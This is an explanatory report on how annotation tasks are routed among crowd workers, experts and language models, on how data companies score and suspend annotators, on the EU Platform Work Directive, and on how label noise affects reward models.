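Two systems from 2015, iCrowd and QASCA, chose tasks for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. iCrowd predicts how well a worker will do a task from their work on similar tasks. Its developers had 25 workers judge 110 answers to questions on six topics, such as hunting and philosophy. Another 53 workers made 360 factual comparisons, such as which of two foods has more calories. The developers collected about ten answers per task, then used them to simulate each assignment rule with three workers per task. iCrowd improved the accuracy of the final answers by about 10% over simpler rules, including random assignment.

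Workers' skills varied a lot by topic. One worker was right on 88% of the questions about books but only 18% of those about the football World Cup. A rule that used a single average accuracy for each worker did badly on the hunting questions, because it relied on someone with a good average who got only 23% of them right. Its final answers there were right 25% of the time, worse than a coin toss. iCrowd gained little on comparisons of cars, where the best worker was right only 76% of the time, compared with over 90% for the best workers on the other three kinds of comparison.

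A live experiment compared QASCA with five other rules for choosing which questions a worker gets. Whenever a worker arrived, each rule picked four questions, and the worker received all 24 in random order. Every rule therefore had the same workers and the same budget, $15 for 3,000 answers on most tasks. QASCA estimated each worker's skill from the answers themselves, using the same kind of EM procedure as Dawid–Skene. It then picked the questions on which that worker's likely answer would most improve the expected result.

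The table compares QASCA with random assignment and with a rule that also aimed to select the most useful questions but did not take the worker into account. The first two rows give accuracy, and the others give an F-score, which combines precision (the share of marked items that are right) with recall (the share of right items that the workers marked).

| Task | Random | Useful questions, any worker | QASCA |
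|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two films is older | 86.4 | 88.0 | 98.3 |
| Sentiment of a tweet | 72.2 | 73.3 | 84.6 |
| Whether two product listings match | 71.1 | 72.0 | 86.0 |
| Finding positive tweets | 80.9 | 83.9 | 95.7 |
| Finding negative tweets | 74.7 | 76.0 | 86.7 |

QASCA gained 12 to 15 points over random assignment, while the rule that ignored the worker gained only 1 to 3. This suggests that most of the benefit came from matching questions to workers. But the experiment compared whole systems, so part of the gap may come from how each system combined answers. It also tested only which questions to give an arriving worker, not which workers a company should seek out.

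### Sending difficult items to experts

A company can also route by the difficulty of the item. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (Yang, Tar and colleagues, 2019) tested this on abstracts of clinical trials. In nearly 5,000 abstracts, crowd workers had already marked the phrases that described the participants, treatments and outcomes. The researchers trained a model on these marks to find such phrases, then tested it on 191 abstracts that medical experts had marked.

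A sentence counted as difficult if the crowd's marks differed from the experts'. Most abstracts had no expert marks, so the researchers compared the crowd's marks with the predictions of a model trained on other abstracts. On the test set, this substitute correlated with the real measure at 0.57 to 0.71. They then trained another model to predict the difficulty score from the sentence alone, and its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.55 to 0.62. A company could therefore roughly estimate a sentence's difficulty before anyone annotated it.

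The simplest use of these predictions was to drop the hardest sentences from the training data. Dropping up to 4% of sentences slightly improved the results for participants and treatments, and dropping up to 6% did so for outcomes. However, Yang and colleagues point out that choosing how much to drop in practice would take extra data.

Giving the hardest sentences less weight worked better. The researchers reduced the weight of sentences with a difficulty score above 0.8, down to half for the very hardest. The F-score rose from 71.9 to 74.7 for participants, from 65.3 to 68.8 for treatments and from 64.4 to 69.2 for outcomes. Weighting by predicted agreement between crowd workers gained less than 2 points. The paper describes an improvement on all measures, but its results show that recall rose by 6 to 10 points while precision fell by 2 to 7, meaning the model found more of the right phrases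 but also marked more wrong ones.

To test routing, the researchers hired five medical experts through Upwork, a freelancing site. For a total of $3,000, the experts re-marked the treatments that the crowd had marked in two groups of abstracts: the 1,000 with the most difficult sentences and 1,000 chosen at random. About 250 abstracts were in both groups. The researchers then trained the model on the experts' marks where they had them and on the crowd's marks for the rest.

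| Training data | F-score for treatments |
|---|---|
| Crowd only | 65.3 |
| Crowd only, with less weight on difficult sentences | 68.8 |
| Experts on 1,000 random abstracts, crowd on the rest | 68.3 |
| Experts on the 1,000 most difficult abstracts, crowd on the rest | 70.3 |
| Experts on both groups, crowd on the rest | 70.6 |

When experts annotated the same number of abstracts, giving them the most difficult ones scored 2 points higher than giving them a random selection. Having experts annotate the 600 most difficult abstracts scored 68.1, almost as high as having them annotate 1,000 random ones. The paper doesn't report a significance test for this comparison.

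The gain came from replacing the crowd's worst annotations. Difficult abstracts were not better training material in themselves, since a model trained only on expert annotations of 1,000 difficult abstracts scored 66.7, slightly below the 67.0 for 1,000 random ones. But replacing the crowd's annotations with the experts' on the same 1,000 abstracts added 8.3 points for the difficult group and 6.5 for the random group.

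Down-weighting gained 3.5 points without any new annotation, compared with the 5.1 points the company would gain from difficulty-based routing. A company should therefore compare routing with better use of its existing labels, as well as with random assignment. Yang and colleagues don't report combining the two methods, which might have gained more than either alone.

The experts' annotations were real, but the routing was simulated. The crowd had already marked every abstract, and the researchers substituted the experts' marks afterwards. The rule treated all five experts as interchangeable, so the experiment shows the value of sending difficult work to a better-qualified group, but not the value of predicting which individual will do it best.

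### Choosing between people and a language model

For preference comparisons, a language model is now often the cheaper alternative to a human annotator. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe HyPER, a system that decides which comparisons need a human label and which a model can label. To develop it, they built MultiPref, a dataset of more than 10,000 comparisons with labels from both GPT-4 and people recruited through Prolific.

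HyPER works in four steps:

1. Make many versions of the training data, each with human labels for some comparisons and GPT-4's labels for the others.
2. Train a reward model on each version and measure its score on RewardBench, a public test of reward models.
3. Fit a formula that predicts this score from the comparisons that went to people. Its inputs are counts, such as how many had long prompts or very similar responses.
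4. Simulate many new mixes, predict the score of each and choose the highest.

Step 3 is necessary because 10,000 comparisons allow 2^10,000 mixes, far too many to train a reward model on each. The formula is a quadratic regression, so it can represent benefits that shrink or reverse. Suppose that sending x thousand safety-related prompts to people changes the score by 4x − x² points. The first thousand would add 3 points, the second would add 1, and the third would subtract 1.

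The reward model trained on HyPER's mix scored 7% to 13% higher on RewardBench than one trained only on human labels or only on GPT-4's. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024), a summary on the website of the research institute Ai2, reports that human labels for about 37% of MultiPref were enough to beat the all-human version. HyPER also found mixes that beat all-human labels on other preference datasets, including HelpSteer2 and AlpacaFarm.

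These comparisons show that mixing the two sources can beat using either alone. They don't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right comparisons for people to label. Measuring that would require testing against a random mix with the same number of human labels. RewardBench is also the test whose scores the formula was trained to predict. When Miranda and colleagues instead used the reward models to pick the best of several responses on other benchmarks, the gain was 2% to 3%.

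HyPER optimises the performance of the trained reward model, not the accuracy of the labels. If people judged a certain kind of prompt more accurately than GPT-4, but GPT-4's labels produced a higher RewardBench score, HyPER would send those prompts to GPT-4. This can be sensible, because the goal is a good reward model, and errors that lower label accuracy equally can affect training differently. But it makes the benchmark the standard of quality, so on a disputed question about harm, HyPER would favour whichever source helped the reward model match the benchmark's answers.

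Human labels helped most on comparisons whose prompts had moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity, such as several requirements in one instruction. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need human labels, and that people may find the most complex prompts at least as hard as a language model does. In the medical study, by contrast, experts added most on the hardest items. This difference is plausible because the people who relabelled the clinical trials had advanced medical training, while HyPER treated human labels as a single source.

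The test simulated routing with existing labels, since every comparison in MultiPref already had both human and GPT-4 labels. GPT-4 is much weaker than current models, so the comparisons worth sending to people have probably changed.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a language model's own labels to find the comparisons it probably got wrong. The language model first labels every comparison, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. To measure how far the reward model agrees with each label, they subtract its score for the rejected response from its score for the chosen one.

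Suppose the language model prefers response A to response B in three comparisons, and the method has set its threshold at 1.5.

| Score of A minus score of B | What happens to the label |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | The method treats it as probably right and keeps it |
| −0.5 | A person checks it |
| −2.5 | The method reverses it without asking anyone |

A reward model's predictions can differ from labels in its own training data because the model learns the pattern of the whole dataset, and some labels don't fit it. After each round of corrections, a new reward model is trained on the improved labels and the process repeats.

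The experiments used two existing datasets of human preferences, one on chatbot replies and one on summaries. Xu and colleagues report that people needed to label only 6% to 7% of the comparisons to match the accuracy of full human annotation. Models trained for further tasks on the resulting data did better than models trained on human labels alone.

The method is weakest where the language model is consistently wrong, because the reward model will learn the same bias and the wrong labels will look safe. As a check, people review a sample of the labels that look safest, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 50 of 50,000 comparisons. A sample that small could reveal a serious misunderstanding of the task, but would probably miss a bias that affects one comparison in a hundred.

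### Matching individuals to tasks under workload limits

HyPER and RLTHF treat people as a single source of feedback. *Task Assignment meets Annotator Modeling* (Moriyama, Nakayama and Baba, 2026) predicts how well each of five annotators will do each task, then uses linear programming to assign tasks within workload or cost limits. The annotators were four crowd workers and Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. Each task was to guess which of four emoji originally followed a tweet.

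A classifier uses the tweet's text to estimate the probability of each of the four emoji, and a confusion matrix records how often each annotator recognises each emoji. An annotator's predicted accuracy on the tweet is the sum, over the four emoji, of the emoji's probability multiplied by the rate at which the annotator recognises it.

The study's figures show how this can change an assignment. The best human annotator was right on 37%, 65%, 27% and 64% of tweets with each of the four emoji, respectively, and the language model on 14%, 37%, 65% and 58%. Suppose the classifier gives a tweet a 70% chance of having had the third emoji and a 10% chance for each of the others. The human's predicted accuracy on that tweet is 36% and the language model's is 56%, although the human is more accurate overall.

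All five annotators labelled all 3,000 tweets, and the researchers replayed each rule on the 450 they had kept for testing, assigning each tweet to one annotator. One version limited each annotator to a fifth of the tweets, and the other limited each annotator's total cost.

| Rule | Accuracy with equal workloads | Accuracy with cost limits | Respected the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39% | 39% | Yes |
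| Each annotator's past accuracy | 39% | 44% | Yes |
| Predicted accuracy on each tweet | 42% | 45% | Yes |
| iCrowd | 47% | 47% | No |
| Learning to defer | 48% | 48% | No |

The version of learning to defer tested here gives each tweet to the annotator with the highest predicted confidence. It had the best result only because it gave every tweet to the best human annotator, whose accuracy was 48%. iCrowd gave that person about 83% of the tweets. Neither allocation would be possible if that person had time for only a fifth of the work.

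When the five annotators had equal workloads, routing by past accuracy did no better than random assignment. Their average accuracy was about 40%, and a rule that ignores the content of the tweets can't be expected to beat that average when workloads are equal. The 3-point gain from predicted accuracy therefore came from giving people tweets that suited them. It amounts to about 14 more correct labels out of 450, and the results varied by about 2 points between runs. With cost limits, the best annotators could be given more work, and predicting accuracy on each tweet added only 1 point to what past accuracy achieved.

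The training data included the correct emoji for 2,100 tweets, which a company starting a new project would not have. The approach also helps only when the classifier is partly accurate. If the classifier could identify the emoji reliably, nobody would need to ask an annotator, and if it got no information from the tweet, it couldn't predict which annotator would suit it. Moriyama and colleagues didn't test giving a task to several annotators, where overlap between their mistakes would matter.

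Computing the assignments is unlikely to be an obstacle. With ten simulated annotators, assigning 10,000 tasks took about 20 seconds and assigning 100,000 took less than five minutes.

### From experiments to large feedback platforms

The evidence is strongest for simple tasks with known answers and weakest for the tasks that feedback platforms now find hardest to assign. QASCA produced large gains in live experiments, but its workers judged films, products and tweets. No comparable live experiment on routing preference comparisons among human annotators appears to have been published.

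*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* comes closest to the preference problem, because its method chooses both the comparison and the annotator. The researchers estimated annotators' β values from the records in PRISM, and report that the method also gave better results when the reward model chose between several responses. But the tests used simulations and existing datasets, so no annotator received a task because of a prediction. In their survey for statisticians, Liu and colleagues write that researchers have not fully studied how well such methods approximate the value of a question when the reward model is a deep network.

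Large platforms have an advantage over these experiments because they keep records of the same people over many projects. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) proves that adapting assignments to earlier answers brings no significant gain when workers do a little work and never return. A platform that can recognise returning annotators and rely on their records has more to gain from adapting assignments.

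Screening annotators can reduce the gain from routing, because it reduces the differences between annotators that routing depends on. Suppose a company can always identify the better of two available annotators for a task. If annotators' accuracies on that task follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, choosing the better one gains about 6 points over choosing at random. If screening has reduced the standard deviation to 3 points, the gain is less than 2 points. Real predictions are imperfect, so they would gain less in both cases. Differences between specialists may remain large after screening, however. A cardiologist and a dermatologist can both pass a test for good doctors, but the cardiologist will probably be better at judging an answer about the heart.

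More accurate labels may also not lead to a better model. QASCA, iCrowd and the emoji study measured only the labels, while the medical routing experiment measured the trained model. Liu and colleagues call the relationship between annotation quality and later performance unclear in *How Humans Help LLMs*. In the RLTHF results, for example, the labels were only as accurate as full human annotation, yet the models trained on them performed better.

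A large platform could answer much of this by assigning a share of its tasks at random and having reviewers check samples of the random and routed tasks without knowing which were which. If routing reduced the error rate from 10% to 8%, checking about 3,200 answers from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The search-rating programme that Peters and colleagues studied had audited more than 42,000 tasks. To test whether the final model also improved, the platform would need to train two reward models, one on each group's data, using equal amounts, and test both on comparisons from outside the two groups.

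## What platforms disclose and what annotators report

No data company appears to have published a test of that kind. Outsiders learn about commercial routing from company posts, job advertisements, patents, and annotators' accounts of how they get work or stop getting it, but these sources rarely cover the same system.

### Scale's fit model

In its June 2026 post on data quality, Scale AI describes a "contributor-project fit model" that estimates how well a contributor (its word for an annotator) will do on a given project. The model uses the person's background, skills, profile and earlier work on Outlier, Scale's platform for distributing tasks. Scale then offers people the projects that suit them best, and says a feedback loop on every project improves the model. In Scale's example, someone with a computer science degree may start with basic coding evaluations and move to more complex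 projects as they show what they can do.

Starting newcomers on simple work limits the damage if the first estimate of their quality is wrong. But Scale describes matching people to projects, not to individual tasks within them. A single score for how well someone fits a medical project would not help Scale send each question to the right specialist.

Scale also runs three automated checks on contributors. One estimates the likelihood that a language model wrote a response. Another looks for unusual behaviour that suggests low effort or inauthentic work, and the third filters out spam and gibberish. Scale gives no false-alarm rate for any of them, and even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags.

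In a separate system called Archie, AI agents check each annotation against the project's rules, and human experts handle the difficult cases. Scale tunes the agents on a set of ideal examples and requires them to match expert reviewers before it uses them. An agent could still agree with experts on 95% of answers, for example, and be wrong about every answer in a specialty that makes up 5% of the work.

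Scale does not explain what outcome the fit model learns to predict. If the model learns from Archie's verdicts, contributors will get more work when their answers pass a language model's review. This could work well where those verdicts are right. But if Archie favoured long explanations, that bias would affect both which answers pass and who gets to write the next ones.

The fit model also needs records that are comparable across projects. Scale AI's job advertisement for a product manager describes its customer projects as running in a "very bespoke style". It lists standardising the data and centrally predicting who will succeed as work still to be done. Without common standards, a 90% pass rate from a lenient reviewer could count for more than an 80% pass rate from a strict one. The June post presents the fit model as a working system but does not describe how far this standardisation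 has gone.

### What the 97% acceptance rate measures

Scale's 97% first-pass acceptance rate measures customer acceptance, not the accuracy of the labels or of the fit model. Customers receive the data only after Archie and human reviewers have had a chance to catch bad work. Suppose annotators produce acceptable answers only 70% of the time, and reviewers pass all the acceptable answers and catch 93% of the rest. About 97% of the delivered answers would then be acceptable, even if Scale had assigned the work at random. If better matching raised the annotators' rate from 70% to 80%, the delivered rate would rise by only about one point. The larger benefit would be a drop in the share of answers Scale had to reject, from 28% to 19%, which the acceptance rate does not measure. A test of the fit model would therefore have to use answers from before that review.

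Acceptance also depends on how carefully the customer checks the work. Scale does not say whether the 97% refers to tasks or batches, or how the labs decide what to accept. If a lab checked 20 answers from each batch and rejected the batch only if more than three were wrong, it would accept about 97% of batches in which 6% of the answers were wrong.

### Scores at other companies

Appen's *How the Human Element Balances AI and Contributor Efforts for Optimal Outcomes* (2023) gives more detail about the design of a scoring system. Appen, a data company that claims more than a million contributors, was still developing the system when it published the post. The design has four main steps:

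1. Collect information about each contributor in a "feature store", including their reliability, capacity, engagement and lifetime value to the company.
2. For a newcomer with no record, fill the gaps with averages for contributors in the same locale.
3. Combine the information into a weighted score and rank contributors for the project.
4. Sort the scores into five tiers, from "Poor" to "Exceptional", for staff to use.

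The weight given to each measure can affect annotators' rankings as much as their work does. Suppose one annotator scores 0.95 for reliability but 0.30 for capacity, because they have little free time, and another scores 0.80 and 0.90. If both measures count equally, the less reliable annotator ranks higher, with 0.85 against 0.63. The more reliable annotator ranks higher only if reliability gets more than 80% of the weight. Appen's system may therefore label someone "Exceptional" who is very useful to the company but not unusually accurate.

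Staff decide what Appen's ranking is for, although Appen describes its ranking method as objective. The method tries many combinations of weights and other settings and simulates how each would change the number of contributors who move from one status to another. If the statuses are stages of recruitment, a model could do well on this test by moving people through recruitment quickly, even if their answers were poor.

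Toloka, a crowdsourcing platform, has let customers set more of the rules themselves. A customer can give each annotator a "skill" score from 0 to 100, based for example on their answers to gold tasks, and admit only those above a chosen score to a set of tasks. Using a fixed threshold is closer to screening than to predicting how well an annotator will do on the next task. Prolific verifies people's identities, then lets customers filter participants by background or approval rate and add attention checks. Peer and colleagues found good data on Prolific, but they compared whole platforms, so they could not tell which check was responsible.

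Mercor uses an automated system to interview applicants before giving them any paid work. According to Bianet, applicants to Mercor and similar companies talk to an AI avatar on video. The system assesses the technical depth of their answers, and it assesses their filler words, words per minute, enunciation and pacing, supposedly as signs of how logically they think. Bianet cites no evidence that these speech features predict good annotation. They could easily reflect whether someone is nervous or speaking a second language.

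Mercor can test whether interview scores predict quality among the people it hires. But if it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants, as it claims, it has no project work from at least 98% of them and can't tell how many would have done well. On Reddit, PhD holders and experienced AI workers who have failed to get a contract say they see no pattern in who gets hired.

### Patents for scoring and suspending workers

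Patents describe scoring systems in more detail than marketing posts do. Freitas, Braga and Pontes (2022), in *Identifying workers in a crowdsourcing or microtasking platform who perform low-quality work*, set out a design for the data company DefinedCrowd. It uses two weighted averages:

gold score = w × test score + (1 − w) × audit score

performance = v × gold score + (1 − v) × speed score

The test score is the share of gold tasks a worker gets right before a job, and the audit score is the share they get right during it. The speed score is the time taken divided by the time expected, capped at 1. It penalises fast experts as much as people who skim the questions, but doesn't penalise slow workers. With equal weights, a worker who scores 0.90 on the test and 0.80 on the audit has a gold score of 0.85. If they finish in half the expected time, their performance falls to 0.675.

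The design also records clicks, scrolling, mouse movements and keystrokes in enough detail to replay the whole session. A model uses these records to predict the quality of a worker's future answers. If the prediction falls below a threshold, the system can flag the worker for manual review or automatically suspend their work or pay.

Freitas and colleagues give less weight to agreement with other workers when a task is more subjective. They define a task's subjectivity as the number of acceptable answers divided by the number of possible ones, so a question with two acceptable answers out of four scores 0.5. This could protect a careful worker who disagrees with the others, but only if the company already recognises that worker's answer as acceptable.

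Two patents from WorkFusion, an automation company, address workers with short records. *Task similarity clusters for worker assessment* (Volkov, Yankelevich and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that estimates how well a worker will do on a task from their results on tasks that need similar skills, giving more weight to more similar tasks. The system can also qualify workers for new tasks in advance and invite them to take part, which is close to the routing loop Scale describes.

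*Worker similarity clusters for worker assessment* (Volkov, Yankelevich and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses other workers' results to assess a worker. The system finds workers who have similar characteristics and similar accuracy on another task, and who have already done enough of the task in question. A model then uses these similarities to flag "fraudulent" answers. The patent defines fraud to include deliberate deception, answers given without regard to accuracy, and answers that are simply "deficient", so an honest mistake could count as fraud.

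The system saves each finding of fraud in the worker's profile and uses the updated profile when it next groups workers. This could make an early error hard to undo. If a newcomer resembles several people with poor records and the system wrongly flags one of the newcomer's answers, the flag increases that resemblance, so the system may evaluate the newcomer's next answers more strictly.

A patent does not show that a company used the system it describes. The granted claims in DefinedCrowd's patent are also narrower than the patent's description. They mainly cover predicting when a worker will finish a set of tasks, and include suspension only as one possible action based on that prediction.

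### What the companies leave out

The documents support claims of different strength.

| Practice | Source | What the source supports |
|---|---|---|
| Scale's fit model and contributor checks | Company post, 2026 | Scale presents them as in use, without independent evidence |
| Scale's 97% acceptance rate | Marketing claim in the same post | Customers accept most deliveries, by Scale's own count |
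| Scale's central prediction across all projects | Job advertisement | A plan |
| Appen's scores and tiers | Company post, 2023 | A system in development at the time |
| DefinedCrowd's suspensions and WorkFusion's similarity scores | Patents, 2020 to 2022 | Designs that the companies may or may not have used |
| Toloka's skills and Prolific's filters | Functions offered to customers | Available for use, with settings that customers choose |
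| Mercor's automated interview | Press reports, 2026 | In use, but with an unknown scoring method |

None of the posts, patents or press reports gives an error rate for a company's predictions about its annotators. They also don't give the number of people a platform suspended by mistake, the share of appeals that succeeded, or the share of registered annotators who receive no work. Peters and colleagues, by contrast, reported how well their model ranked errors in each kind of search rating.

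They also omit error rates by country, first language, age or disability, and an overall rate could hide large differences between groups. For example, if a fifth of genuine annotators work in a second language, a check that wrongly flags 2% of all genuine annotators could be flagging 6% of those working in a second language and only 1% of everyone else. A company would need to compare the two groups to find this out, and annotators cannot do so from their own accounts.

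### What annotators report

The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA, 2025) and TechEquity, an advocacy group, released *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* on 30 September 2025. The study combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews of about an hour each. The researchers tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through workers' networks between April and July. Respondents worked for 28 companies, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

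Half of respondents said the metrics they had to meet to stay in good standing were somewhat unclear, 36% said they were very unclear, and 14% said they were completely clear. A worker at the contractor Digitive said no one had given her a straight answer about what data the company collected or why.

The study also found that 31% of respondents had been suspended, although the accompanying text has "nearly a quarter". Of those suspended, 88% received no pay during the suspension. A former Outlier worker described losing access for three months over an alleged breach of community guidelines. Support replied with what looked like a template. The worker then wrote to say goodbye to a manager, who later got the account restored.

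Another former Outlier worker, an expert in business, said a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their answer. Managers sometimes told people to raise their average by doing more good work instead of dealing with their appeals. An annotator with nine accepted tasks and one mistaken rejection has a 90% pass rate, and would need ten more acceptances in a row to reach 95%. The mistaken rejection would stay in the record, and a model trained on such records would learn from it.

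High accuracy targets make short records especially risky. One GlobalLogic worker said the company expected 97% accuracy even though its written guidance didn't cover many of the AI responses that raters saw. Anyone with fewer than 34 checked answers would fall below that target after a single mistake. An annotator with a true long-run accuracy of 97% has about a 46% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 checked answers. The study does not report how many answers GlobalLogic checks or what happens to people who miss the target.

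Some accounts suggest that companies made little use of the skills they recruited for. One worker with a PhD said a company sought experts in particular areas of biology, then gave them almost entirely the same work as people without advanced degrees. Only 13% of respondents said they never received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

A change in Google's instructions also affected who judged specialised answers. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters of its Gemini model to skip specialised material if they lacked the expertise. Raters could therefore correct a bad assignment after reading the question, without any predictive model. In late 2024, Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater may now get a low accuracy score simply because the system keeps sending unsuitable tasks.

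Time limits can lower scores too. More than half of the respondents who had to meet estimated task times said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. More than 60% said they skipped or escalated tasks for this reason at least occasionally. If a company counts these skips as a sign of low ability, it will underrate annotators who were given too little time.

In the survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% received pay when no tasks were available. More than half (53%) received no pay for taking qualification tests. One worker who had used several platforms, including Outlier, said that a person could pass an unpaid test and still get no work.

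### Several reasons for an empty queue

A lack of tasks is weak evidence that an algorithm has judged an annotator's work as poor, because annotators can also lose work when a project's workforce grows or the project ends. In 2026, Bianet reported on two annotators whose loss of work could be explained this way. One, a communications expert it calls Victoria, went from about 20 hours of paid work a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks. The project's workforce had tripled while she was on it, and new tasks disappeared within seconds. The other, called Deniz, lost his work after two years when Yandex, a Russian technology company, ended a project and told his whole team of 30 by email.

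An annotator with a low predicted score could see the same empty queue as Victoria. To tell whether a low score was the cause, an investigator would need the company's records of who was available, what scores they had and which tasks each person received. Personal accounts, especially those supported by messages and payment records, can establish that someone lost work, got no useful explanation or had no effective way to appeal, but usually not which signal caused the loss.

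The suspended Outlier worker concluded that an automated flag was probably responsible. The behavioural checks in Scale's 2026 post make this plausible. That the manager got the account restored doesn't prove it, because a staff member could also have made the original mistake. The case shows that the platform suspended a worker one of its managers wanted back, and that the normal support channel didn't correct the decision.

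Surveys are better at showing that a problem is widespread within a group than at measuring how common it is across an industry. If the 160 respondents were a random sample, the 31% suspension figure would have a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 38%, but they were not, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to take part. For example, if 15% of all data workers had been suspended and were two and a half times as likely as the rest to respond, they would make up about 31% of respondents. The bias could also run the other way, because people who permanently lost their accounts may have left the networks through which the survey circulated.

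Interviews in Europe also suggest that workers get limited information. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports on a study in which researcher Ter Hoeven and her team interviewed 137 data workers in person. Ter Hoeven says algorithms determine whether people get a task and sometimes what they earn, often in unclear ways. About 8% of the workers in the study depended completely on data work as their main income, and they suffered most from poor conditions. A wrongly low score would harm these people far more than it would harm someone who does the work out of interest.

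Lawsuits have also challenged data companies, though more over pay, privacy and employment status than over the accuracy of scores. Bianet reports that several class actions against Mercor in April 2026 followed a security breach that exposed recorded interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers. That month, Scale agreed to settle complaints that included unpaid waiting time and invasive screen monitoring for $12.5 million. Bianet reports no court findings about how either company scores annotators.

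### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), could give some annotators access to information that companies have not published. It sets rules for companies that organise paid work through apps and websites. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

The directive gives workers the right to be informed about the automated systems that manage them, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* explains. It does not ban automated task assignment, but platforms must also tell workers' representatives about these systems and consult them before introducing or substantially changing one.

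The rules are stricter for account restrictions. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), a statement issued two days before the deadline, describes a ban on firing by algorithm. Lexgo, a Belgian legal information site, adds that platforms must explain suspensions and terminations and may not leave decisions that significantly affect workers to automated systems alone. Under these rules, a platform using the system in DefinedCrowd's patent could still flag a low-scoring worker for manual review, but it could not let the software suspend that person by itself.

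Human review may not protect annotators much if reviewers simply confirm the software's recommendation. A reviewer who handled 200 suspensions in an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes for each, which is not enough to reread several long pieces of expert writing.

The directive also bars platforms from processing data about a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, and from collecting personal data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. Platforms may be allowed to count words per minute in an interview, but using someone's voice to infer confidence or enthusiasm would be harder to defend. Restrictions on using biometric data to identify people could affect attempts to detect account sharing from typing patterns.

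The law covers people who do platform work in the EU, wherever the platform is based (Alvarado, 2026, *EU Platform Work Directive*). An annotator in Milan could therefore have rights against a company in San Francisco, but an annotator in Nairobi or Manila would not. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, says sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia and South Asia are crucial to AI development but absent from policy discussions about workers' welfare.

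The directive isn't limited to deliveries and taxi rides, since Human Rights Watch includes translation in its examples of the work covered. Annotation is not among those examples, but paid annotation that a platform organises with automated systems appears to fit the same description. Whether a particular data company counts as a platform will depend on how it operates and on national law.

The rules on automated management also protect self-employed people, which matters because many annotators work as contractors. A separate rule presumes that someone is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. For contracts that existed on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date, as Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains.

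Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026). A Hungarian report by 444, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had completed consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. In late November, Human Rights Watch had counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft.

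These delays matter because an annotator generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law gives it effect. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and the court may fine them, but a fine would not restore an annotator's account. Even in the four countries that met the deadline, it is too early to know how platforms will respond to the law.

National laws and courts will also have to deal with annotators who keep their accounts but receive no tasks. A suspension is an identifiable decision that a person can review and explain. A long series of low rankings can cost an annotator the same income without anyone deciding to exclude them, and it is not yet clear when such a series would count as a significant decision that needs human review.

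## Reanalyses of preference data: what filtering and weighting annotators do to labels and models

Companies keep their annotator scores private, but a few public preference datasets record each annotator's answers. Researchers can score those annotators, drop some or give them less weight, and see how the labels change. Some also train a model on the resulting data. These reanalyses test the scores used for routing but not routing itself, because they don't change who received each task. They still give some idea of what routing would do, because a company that routes by a score gets most of its data from the people a filter on that score would keep.

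### How random errors reach a reward model

Suppose 90% of annotators truly prefer response A to response B, but 20% of answers enter the record reversed, at random. Response A then wins only 74% of the recorded comparisons:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two responses' scores is the log-odds of the preference, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers favoring the higher-scored response. The gap is 2.20 when p is 90% and 1.05 when p is 74%. If only 10% of answers are reversed, p is 82% and the gap is 1.52.

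| True share preferring A | True gap | Gap with 10% reversed | Gap with 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 |

The better response stays ahead in every row, but the largest gaps shrink the most. With 20% of answers reversed, even a response that everyone prefers has an estimated lead of only 1.39.

The size of the reward gap affects how far training moves the language model. Liu and colleagues show in their survey of RLHF that the ideal trained model multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If τ is 1, a gap of 2.20 multiplies A's probability relative to B's by nine, and a gap of 1.05 multiplies it by less than three. A developer could lower τ to compensate, but no single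 value would make up for the noise in every gap, because the noise shrinks the gaps by different proportions.

### Errors that do not average out

Now suppose the errors all favour longer responses. 55% of annotators truly prefer the shorter of two responses, but a fifth of them pick the longer one out of habit. The shorter response's recorded share is 0.55 × 0.8, or 44%, so it loses. Only 11% of the labels are wrong, and reversing the same number at random would have left the shorter response ahead with 54%. Adding more annotators with the same habit would make the 44% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

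Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared how random and systematic label errors affect a trained model. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on Anthropic's public preference data. With the original labels, the model's preferences matched 63.3% of the test comparisons. Reversing 10% of the training labels at random lowered this to 62.3%. Reversing 10% according to length, so that shorter responses tended to win, lowered it to 51.7%, barely better than guessing. Human biases are less regular than a fixed rule about length, so they may do less damage.

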